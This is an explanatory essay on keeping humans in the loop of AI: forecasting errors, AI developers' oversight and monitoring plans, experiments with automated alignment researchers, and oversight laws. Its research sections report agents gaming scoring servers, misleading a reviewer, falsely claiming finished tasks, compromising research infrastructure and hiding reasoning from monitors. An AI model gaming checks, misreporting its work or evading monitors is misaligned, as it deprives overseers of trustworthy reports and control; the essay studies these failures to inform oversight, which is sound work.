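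| Public can use driverless cars by 2017 | 2012 | Removed for some rides | Phoenix, 2020 | About three years |
| Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021 | 2016 | Removed for most rides | Still untrue in 2026 | At least five years |

### Why famous failures cannot give a rate

The table combines famous examples of both kinds of error, so its balance doesn't show which kind is more common. Suppose forecasters made 20 retention errors and 20 premature-removal errors, and later writers quoted 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. A reader would find six retention errors and two premature-removal errors, and wrongly conclude that forecasters make retention errors three times as often.

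The bias could just as easily run the other way. A bold claim like Simon's is easy to find and quote, but many retention errors are assumptions that nobody argued for, such as the Globex designers' belief that a person would type every order. Retention errors can also take longer to discover, because an undated forecast that people will stay fails only when they leave, whereas a forecast that they will be gone by 2021 can be checked that year. Any list drawn up today therefore misses the retention errors that haven't been discovered yet, including any in current plans for AI.

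Lists of failures also leave out successes, such as Black's correct 1971 forecast that computers could run a stock exchange. Without the correct forecasts, nobody can work out how often forecasters were wrong. Repetition is another problem. Work and Matheny relied on the same 2005 chess tournament, so their statements are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

A fair sample would start from a source chosen without regard to whether its forecasts came true, such as every article about automation in a few trade journals between 1950 and 1980. One group of readers, who would not see the authors' names, would record each forecast's task, its date, and whether it was about what machines could do or whether people would leave. A second group would find out what had happened. The researchers would keep the correct forecasts in the sample and report how many forecasts they could not score. Work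 quoted a forecast in 2015 that would probably be among those, a bank's prediction that smart machines would perform 45% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10%. Ordinary employment statistics cannot show whether it came true because they count workers, not tasks.

The sample would also need to be large. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a sample of 30 independent errors would still split 20 to 10, or more unevenly, about one time in ten.

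### One occupation in about 270

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen avoided hand-picked cases by checking whether each of the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census still existed in 2010. Most did. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology replaced the old one, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation.

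This is good evidence against forecasts that whole occupations will soon vanish. It is much weaker evidence about human checkpoints, because an occupation can survive after losing its defining task. Telephone operators still appeared in the 2010 figures, decades after callers had stopped needing one to place an ordinary call. The 1950 census counted "airplane pilots and navigators" as a single occupation, so navigators could disappear from cockpits without changing Bessen's total. Similarly, War on the Rocks points out that computers alone now play the best chess, but people remain the focus of the chess world.

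An occupation can even grow while machines take over most of its work. In Bessen's example, machines cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98% during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers rose. With each yard needing 2% of the old labour, employment grows if people buy more than 50 times as much cloth. Cheaper cloth made that possible for a long time because most people had owned very few clothes. Radiologists may have benefited in the same way, as hospitals order more scans and still need someone to consult other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

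The elevator operator is an especially relevant case for AI oversight. Kasparov recalled in Conversations with Tyler that people thought elevators without operators were too dangerous until a major strike in New York changed their minds. If his account is right, operators were there partly to reassure passengers who distrusted the machine. AI overseers are also there because of distrust, and the elevator case shows that distrust can keep a person in a role for years, but not permanently.

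### Two forecasts still open

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to keep control of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Industrial machines moved people from physical labour to operating and minding machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying tasks, monitoring systems and auditing results. They do not expect a person to approve every output. They think firms will pay for control largely because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

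*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes people losing control at the leading AI company. In 2027 the company's AI agents take over most of its research and make progress ten times faster. Human researchers can no longer follow the work, and a shrinking group of managers depends on AI systems to explain what other AI systems are doing. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called this roughly their median guess. They estimated a year for the change from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that outperforms people at everything, but thought it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

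Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if AI took over more and more consequential work while people spent a shrinking share of their working time controlling it, and the firms that cut supervision suffered no more from errors than their rivals did. For example, an insurer might let AI settle nearly all its claims, then dismiss most of the people who set the AI's rules, checked samples of its decisions and heard appeals, without losing money or customers. This test works only if "control" means being able to change what the system does.

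*AI 2027* would be wrong if AI learned to do most of a research engineer's job and, five years later, human researchers still understood the research well enough to direct it. A developer could test this by choosing the ten changes that most improved its latest model and asking staff who had not worked on them to explain each one and predict what would happen without it. If they could explain the changes only by repeating an AI system's summary, the scenario would be right on this point, even if it had the year wrong. If AI never learned to do most of the job, the scenario would fail at an earlier step.

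The two forecasts could both look right for a while, since AI research might move too fast for humans to supervise at a few companies while most other workplaces were still hiring people to supervise AI. An earlier sign might be how well AI handles long research projects. In 2025, METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with strong records in general forecasting. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would speed up at least threefold before 2029, and the general forecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

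## Where AI developers' oversight plans put people

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect AI to do a growing share of AI research, including the research meant to keep AI safe. Their published plans differ in what they leave to people, and the main points to compare are who makes the final judgement, at what stage, for how long, and what the company will do if people can't keep up. The plans show only what each company intended when it published them. OpenAI, for example, dissolved the team behind its best-known plan within a year.

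### Google DeepMind's help for human judges

Shah and colleagues worry that an AI system could confidently give an answer it knows to be wrong, and make it convincing enough to pass human review. Their first defence is *amplified oversight*, DeepMind's term for scalable oversight. DeepMind uses the resulting AI-assisted judgements to train the model, and researchers work out which tasks need oversight for the model to behave well on the rest.

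The second defence is a backup in case the first fails. DeepMind would treat the model as a company treats an employee who might be a spy, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues expect monitoring to get better as AI improves. They also warn that training a model to satisfy its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour rather than avoid it.

The approach covers AI that matches roughly the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to future work. They also assume that AI improves without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, which would let DeepMind test its methods on one generation of models before relying on them for the next.

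DeepMind doesn't assume that the generations will arrive slowly. If automated research produced five of them in a month, progress could still be gradual in DeepMind's sense, but people would have only six days to study each one. DeepMind expects AI to take on more of the safety work in that situation, so its plan for when people fall behind is largely to use more AI.

### OpenAI's plans in 2023 and 2026

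OpenAI also came to expect gradual progress. It once thought the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would be a sudden break. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* instead describes the first AGI as one of many points in that progress.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team assumed that people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, test it thoroughly, and then run it with large amounts of computing power to align its more capable successors. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team gave itself four years. Under the plan, human judgement would matter most at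 the start, when people decided whether to trust the first automated researcher.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team but kept the goal. It now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and current chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argue that OpenAI will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. They give people a more lasting role than the 2023 plan did. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they write, because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing.

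OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company divided research between people and AI in September 2026. Its AI could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents write. This is weak evidence that people make the decisions, because stating a decision takes far fewer words than writing the program that carries it out.

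The decision to deploy a model is a human checkpoint because people must approve the release. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if safety work falls behind, and it has done so at least once. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

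A second restriction, in August, shows that limiting one model may do little to slow a company down. After finding early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed it to run only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

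In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals, so he treats keeping people involved as an unsolved problem. He doubts that any laboratory can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But he also writes that OpenAI is working towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. A company that believes this will expect to fall behind if it slows down alone.

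### Reading a model's reasoning

People can stop a model only if they notice that something is wrong. OpenAI's main tool for noticing problems has been the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The company rewards the model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning in this text, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there.

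Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the same concern at Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. By December 2026 it was prioritizing research likely to help safety work within 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

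*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns a language model's internal activity into text. One AI model describes a set of the language model's internal numbers, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about what the numbers represent. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool helped find cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

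The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and a person cannot check them by looking at the numbers. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence. People using them depend on one AI system's description of another, whereas a full explanation of the network might have let them judge a model for themselves. AI auditing agents can read the descriptions too.

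### Nine agents and an open research problem

After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic, where he helped run a small-scale experiment resembling the superalignment plan. In the experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The strong and weak models were both small, with about 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

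Wen and colleagues scored each method by its *performance gap recovered*:

(trained strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct answers − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's judgements recovers 15 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 0.75.

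Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared code and findings with one another. Their work took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they chose their methods partly by test score. Even so, few research teams could raise the score from 0.23 to 0.97 for $18,000.

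People also contributed to the agents' result by giving each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. When Wen and colleagues left the directions out, the agents converged on a few approaches and improved more slowly.

The agents also tried to game the scoring, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they did not need the weak model. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained a model many times from different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. They did this only for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only when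 agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues tested two of the ideas on new maths and programming data. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on maths. They then tried a different idea, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

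This idea combined the weak model's judgement of each example with the strong model's own guess, giving more weight to whichever seemed more reliable. On the production data, the strong model's guesses were too uncertain to correct many mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out those guesses badly, so a better attempt might work. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents used to develop them.

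Wen and colleagues conclude that the scarce human skill will be designing good tests, because agents can already propose and try ideas. For now, the researchers can understand the agents' methods in much less time than it would take to invent them, but they expect this to become harder if developers reward agents only for results. They suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

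### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents the more practical job of training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each team had up to 48 hours and three to five benchmarks (standard tests) to improve on, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. For all ten behaviours, the model trained with the team's top method did better than the original on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

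The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Yueh-Han and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

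Human ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that began from one did about as well as thirty that did not. In the April experiment, human directions had helped because they were broad and led each agent to try something different. The August ideas were specific proposals, and giving five agents five different ones still made no difference.

In this experiment, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training a model. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the code, and the scoring system rejected any method that had not passed this review. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them.

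A later scan found cheating in 39 cases. In 26, an agent reran the same model hoping for a lucky score, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was a method the researchers reported. The reviewer was the same model as the agents, though, so it may have missed tricks for the same reasons the agents found them acceptable.

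The fixes also probably made the models worse at following instructions, which the automatic checks missed. The scoring system rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it could not detect a drop in instruction-following of less than about 11 to 13 points. With the reported methods, instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so someone had to look at the ten results together to notice the pattern. If chance alone had moved the scores, all ten would have fallen only about once in 1,000 times, though the real odds are less extreme because the ten runs used the same questions and shared some models.

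The last test came closest to the superalignment plan. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### The argument from undetected errors

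Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that handing alignment research to AI could go badly wrong even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Their argument is about what happens to people who stay in the process as judges.

A company might use its current agents to help find out whether the next generation is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is high enough, the company would deploy the model and use it to help assess the one after that.

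Nobody can measure safety directly, because that would mean giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how strongly a good result on a substitute suggests that the powerful model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning it has no clear standard of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

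If people train agents by approving or rejecting this kind of work, the agents learn to produce work that people approve. Training removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the kinds that reviewers miss.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Few human researchers would do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely, and later agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

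Even correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment. Suppose a company runs ten studies, each with a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about six in a million. But if there is also a 5% chance that the studies share a false assumption that would make them all clear the model, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate, in its current form, can solve this, because it breaks a claim into logical steps and does not combine uncertain, overlapping evidence.

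In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. But if an AI company makes a mistake in assessing a model, it may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake, and may then rely on that model for the next assessment.

People stay involved throughout this process. At first they set the research goals and write the safety assessment. Later the agents choose research directions and write much of the assessment, while people evaluate it and decide where to spend money, as a funding body does. People could still refuse to deploy the model, but they would have no good reason to, because the evidence would look convincing.

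Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible programming tasks in 29% of attempts. They accept that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today, so the claim that the errors will become harder to catch is a forecast. They suggest testing it by having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another use AI to look for them.

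### The case for automating anyway

Yueh-Han and colleagues reply that in their experiment "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This is a good answer for behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. A method's score on a hidden benchmark doesn't depend on how persuasive the method sounds, and a method that passes the benchmark and an audit, and also works on a larger model, has survived more checks than many human ideas do.

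But people still chose the benchmarks. For each candidate, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before deciding whether it measured the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement. The April agents found shortcuts in tests that experts had worked hard to make resistant to gaming. Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of failure may have no benchmark.

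A stronger reply is that people have limited time. Wen and colleagues point out that working on well-defined problems takes researchers away from the vague ones that most need human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human researchers also make undetected errors. If AI speeds up the work that makes models more capable, safety research done only by people may fall behind and leave more problems unexamined. This is a strong argument for giving AI the work that a test can check, but a much weaker one for letting AI write the final safety assessment, for which no such test exists.

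### Three kinds of plan and the charge of retention error

| Plan | Who makes the final judgement | At what stage | For how long | If people cannot keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | People, with AI help | Training, then monitoring | Until AI goes well beyond the most skilled people; later stages left to future work | AI takes on more safety work |
| OpenAI superalignment, 2023 | People at first, then AI | Testing the first automated researcher | Four-year target | AI does the alignment research |
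| OpenAI, 2026 | People | Setting priorities; deciding to scale, pause or deploy | Indefinitely, as an aim | Slow down or stop |
| Anthropic's automated researchers, 2026 | Tests that people choose, with AI review of each method | Before the agents start and after they finish | No date | Train agents to make their work easier to follow |
| Anthropic's interpretability team, 2026 | People, helped by AI tools | Audits before release, then monitoring | Results wanted within 18 months | Inspect internal activity instead of written reasoning |

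Some of these plans assume that people will keep exercising judgement. Yueh-Han and colleagues propose that people choose the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine the results. Google DeepMind's approach partly shares this assumption, but it has a stated limit and allows for AI to take over some of the work.

The superalignment plan used human judgement only to start a chain of AI overseers. People would check the first, and each one would then help to check the next. The main danger is that a mistake passes down the chain. If each handover has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten handovers are all sound is only about 60%, assuming the risks are independent and nobody corrects a mistake later.

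In OpenAI's 2026 statements, Altman and Pachocki say they want people to decide what is worth doing, even if AI could decide it better.

The charge of retention error applies most to the first kind of plan. If agents learn to design better safety tests than people can, a plan that reserves this job for people will have repeated the mistake of Globex's designers, who assumed that a person would type every order. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to produce their own measures eventually. But Anthropic's researchers describe a division of labour that works now and don't say when it will end, so their proposal is hard to judge as a forecast. The charge applies less to DeepMind because it already plans for AI to take over some of the overseers' work.

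The charge does not fit the superalignment plan, which expected people to hand over the work. If that plan was wrong, it was more likely to remove people too early. The charge also does not describe the failure that Bowkis and colleagues fear, in which people stay in the loop with a veto but can no longer tell when to use it. The history of telephone operators offers little guidance on that failure, because callers knew at once when they had reached a wrong number.

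OpenAI is choosing to keep people, not forecasting that they will remain necessary, and that choice depends on the company continuing to pay for them. AT&T also kept its operators partly by choice, but changed its advice once machines looked likely to save a lot of money. OpenAI faces competitors who may not slow down when it does. Pachocki seems to recognise this, and wants the commitments that companies now make voluntarily to become widely mandatory and be enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

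## Laws that require a human overseer

Some governments already require human oversight of certain automated systems. These rules can require a person to be present, competent, or able to change the result. The main European and American rules combine these requirements differently, and they rarely require the system to wait for human approval.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness, or serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system, the "provider", to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

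*Article 14*, which the European Commission's page reproduces as amended in July 2026, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

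The organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", must supply the overseer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them.

The Act therefore requires overseers to be competent and able to change the result, but it is vaguer about whether they must take part in each decision. A company that uses AI to reject job applicants, for example, could have an employee approve each rejection. It could also put the employee "on the loop", watching a dashboard with a stop button while the AI sends rejections without waiting for approval. Article 14 could allow either arrangement, as long as the oversight suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

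Article 14 requires human confirmation for one kind of system, those that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, if they consider the check disproportionate.

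Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours after starting. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data linked to it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

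### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of an older EU law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision, so a human may become involved only after the machine has decided, and only if someone complains.

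The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. If a bank employee signs off each refusal, the bank can argue that Article 22 no longer applies. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in 2018 by adopting guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores and left lending decisions to banks. The court ruled that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Having a person at the bank sign off on the lending decision was therefore not enough to take the score outside Article 22.

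The UK, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has replaced Article 22 with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The version published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to "meaningful human involvement", which makes a token reviewer harder to defend. But the reform also lets companies automate more kinds of decisions, as long as people can ask for a human review.

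### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The human judgment may consist of deciding to switch the weapon on in a particular area and for a limited time. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term.

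The directive is more specific about what happens before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and operators must be trained. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships from sudden mass attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

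| Rule | Must a person be present? | Must they be competent? | Can they change the result? | Must the system wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone must have the job, but need not review every decision | Yes | Yes | Only for remote biometric identification, with exemptions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or often only on request afterwards if an exception applies | Yes, under regulators' guidance | Yes | Only if no exception applies |
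| US Directive 3000.09 | When someone decides to use the weapon | Yes, through training | Before activation, and afterwards if the weapon has an override | Not for each target |

### How an overseer can protect a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, a claim that experiments can test. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human who checks the output, and then has less reason to fix or abandon the algorithm.

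Suppose a welfare office buys a tool that flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent, and 200 of them are honest. The law requires a caseworker to review every flag, and the caseworkers clear ten of the honest claimants. The other 190 still lose their benefits, but the office can say that a human made each decision. Without the caseworkers, the office might have rejected the tool because of its error rate.

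Manheim and Homewood similarly warn that a person whose job is to approve a computer's decision can give "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's fear that the human in the loop will become an "empty procedural shell". Some companies seem to be heading that way. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams required to document human oversight under Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

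Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review both claims. Regulators treat cockpit crews in a similar way, requiring the manufacturer to show that the proposed crew can cope.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. That person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the people who built it. The crash of Air France 447 is one of her examples. In the welfare office, a caseworker who has to review 200 flags a day might be disciplined for missing a bad one, although a manager set the quota and a vendor built the tool.

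### What a legal duty adds

These objections are strongest against a rule that only requires a person to be present. The AI Act also requires record-keeping and sets penalties. Under Article 26, deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the authorities. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for large companies that break these rules.

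If a company's logs show that one employee approved 600 rejections of job applicants in an hour, or one every six seconds, a regulator could argue that the company had failed to support its overseer. The regulator would not have to prove that any particular rejection was wrong. If the law did not require oversight, the same log might be evidence only that the employee was efficient. The threat of a fine also helps a manager argue for the budget to pay for a second reviewer.

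This also partly addresses Elish's concern, because Article 26 places its duties on the organisation, not the employee. An employer could still blame the employee internally, but would find it harder to make the employee pay the fine.

How well this works will depend on enforcement. A log can show how quickly someone clicked, but not whether they thought about the decision. Before selling a system, providers mostly judge for themselves whether it complies, so the Act falls well short of requiring the proof that Green wants. The high-risk duties have not started, so there is no record yet of regulators punishing anyone for appointing a token overseer.

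### Where AI agents strain the rules

The EU first proposed the AI Act in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents badly, partly because many of them are not high-risk under it. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a vending machine is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14, which requires human oversight, probably would not apply. Nor would it apply to most uses of a coding agent. It can also be unclear whether a use is high-risk. The paper cites an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which could not be conclusively classified.

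Even where Article 14 applies, it assumes that an overseer can follow what the system is doing and stop it "in a safe state". An agent may act too quickly for anyone to follow, and there may be no safe state to return to. If an agent has already sent 300 emails to the wrong customers, a stop button can only prevent it from sending more. An automatic kill switch has a different weakness, because someone must specify in advance which events should trigger it.

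Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not carry them out. This reading is debatable because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. The article leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", wording that seems to imply they will implement the measures. If the instructions require a human to review every rejection, a company that skipped the reviews would have trouble claiming that it had complied.

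### The fly that stood in for the group

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, examines what overseeing an agent involves in practice. It draws on interviews and fieldwork, some of it in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory work properly. The scientists gave the agents set tasks, then examined the results and the records of how the agents had worked.

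In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the output. But when the lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, looked at the agent's steps, he called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent had used one fly to represent all of them, and that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

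Checking an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words.

Passi and Singh conclude from such cases that overseers can usefully intervene only if they know what a system can do, see what it is doing and control how it works. In the products they observed, developers had concentrated on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done. The text of Article 14 covers intervention and its three prerequisites, so the study's findings cast more doubt on whether today's agents could comply with it than on its wording.

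The study describes a few cases from a laboratory whose job was to look for errors, so it cannot show how often overseers miss them. Ryo caught the shortcut because he knew the correct method and had time to read the agent's records. This supports laws that require competent overseers, if employers also give them the time. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, and secure the right to inspect a vendor's logs after a failure.

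They also claim that human oversight "will always be necessary" because better agents will still fail sometimes. This does not follow, because if another AI system could spot such shortcuts more reliably than Ryo, a laboratory might no longer need a person to look for the failures, even though agents would still fail. The claim is a forecast with no end date and could turn out to be a retention error.

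### Auditors and evaluators in the United States

In 2026, US proposals for advanced AI mostly called for people to oversee the companies that develop it. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out a 29 September accord, which *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes as voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work without them.

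Members of Congress have gone further, though none of their proposals is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would be a human checkpoint because the company would have to wait for a decision. Evaluators inside the company could notice problems earlier, but their presence alone would not make the company wait.

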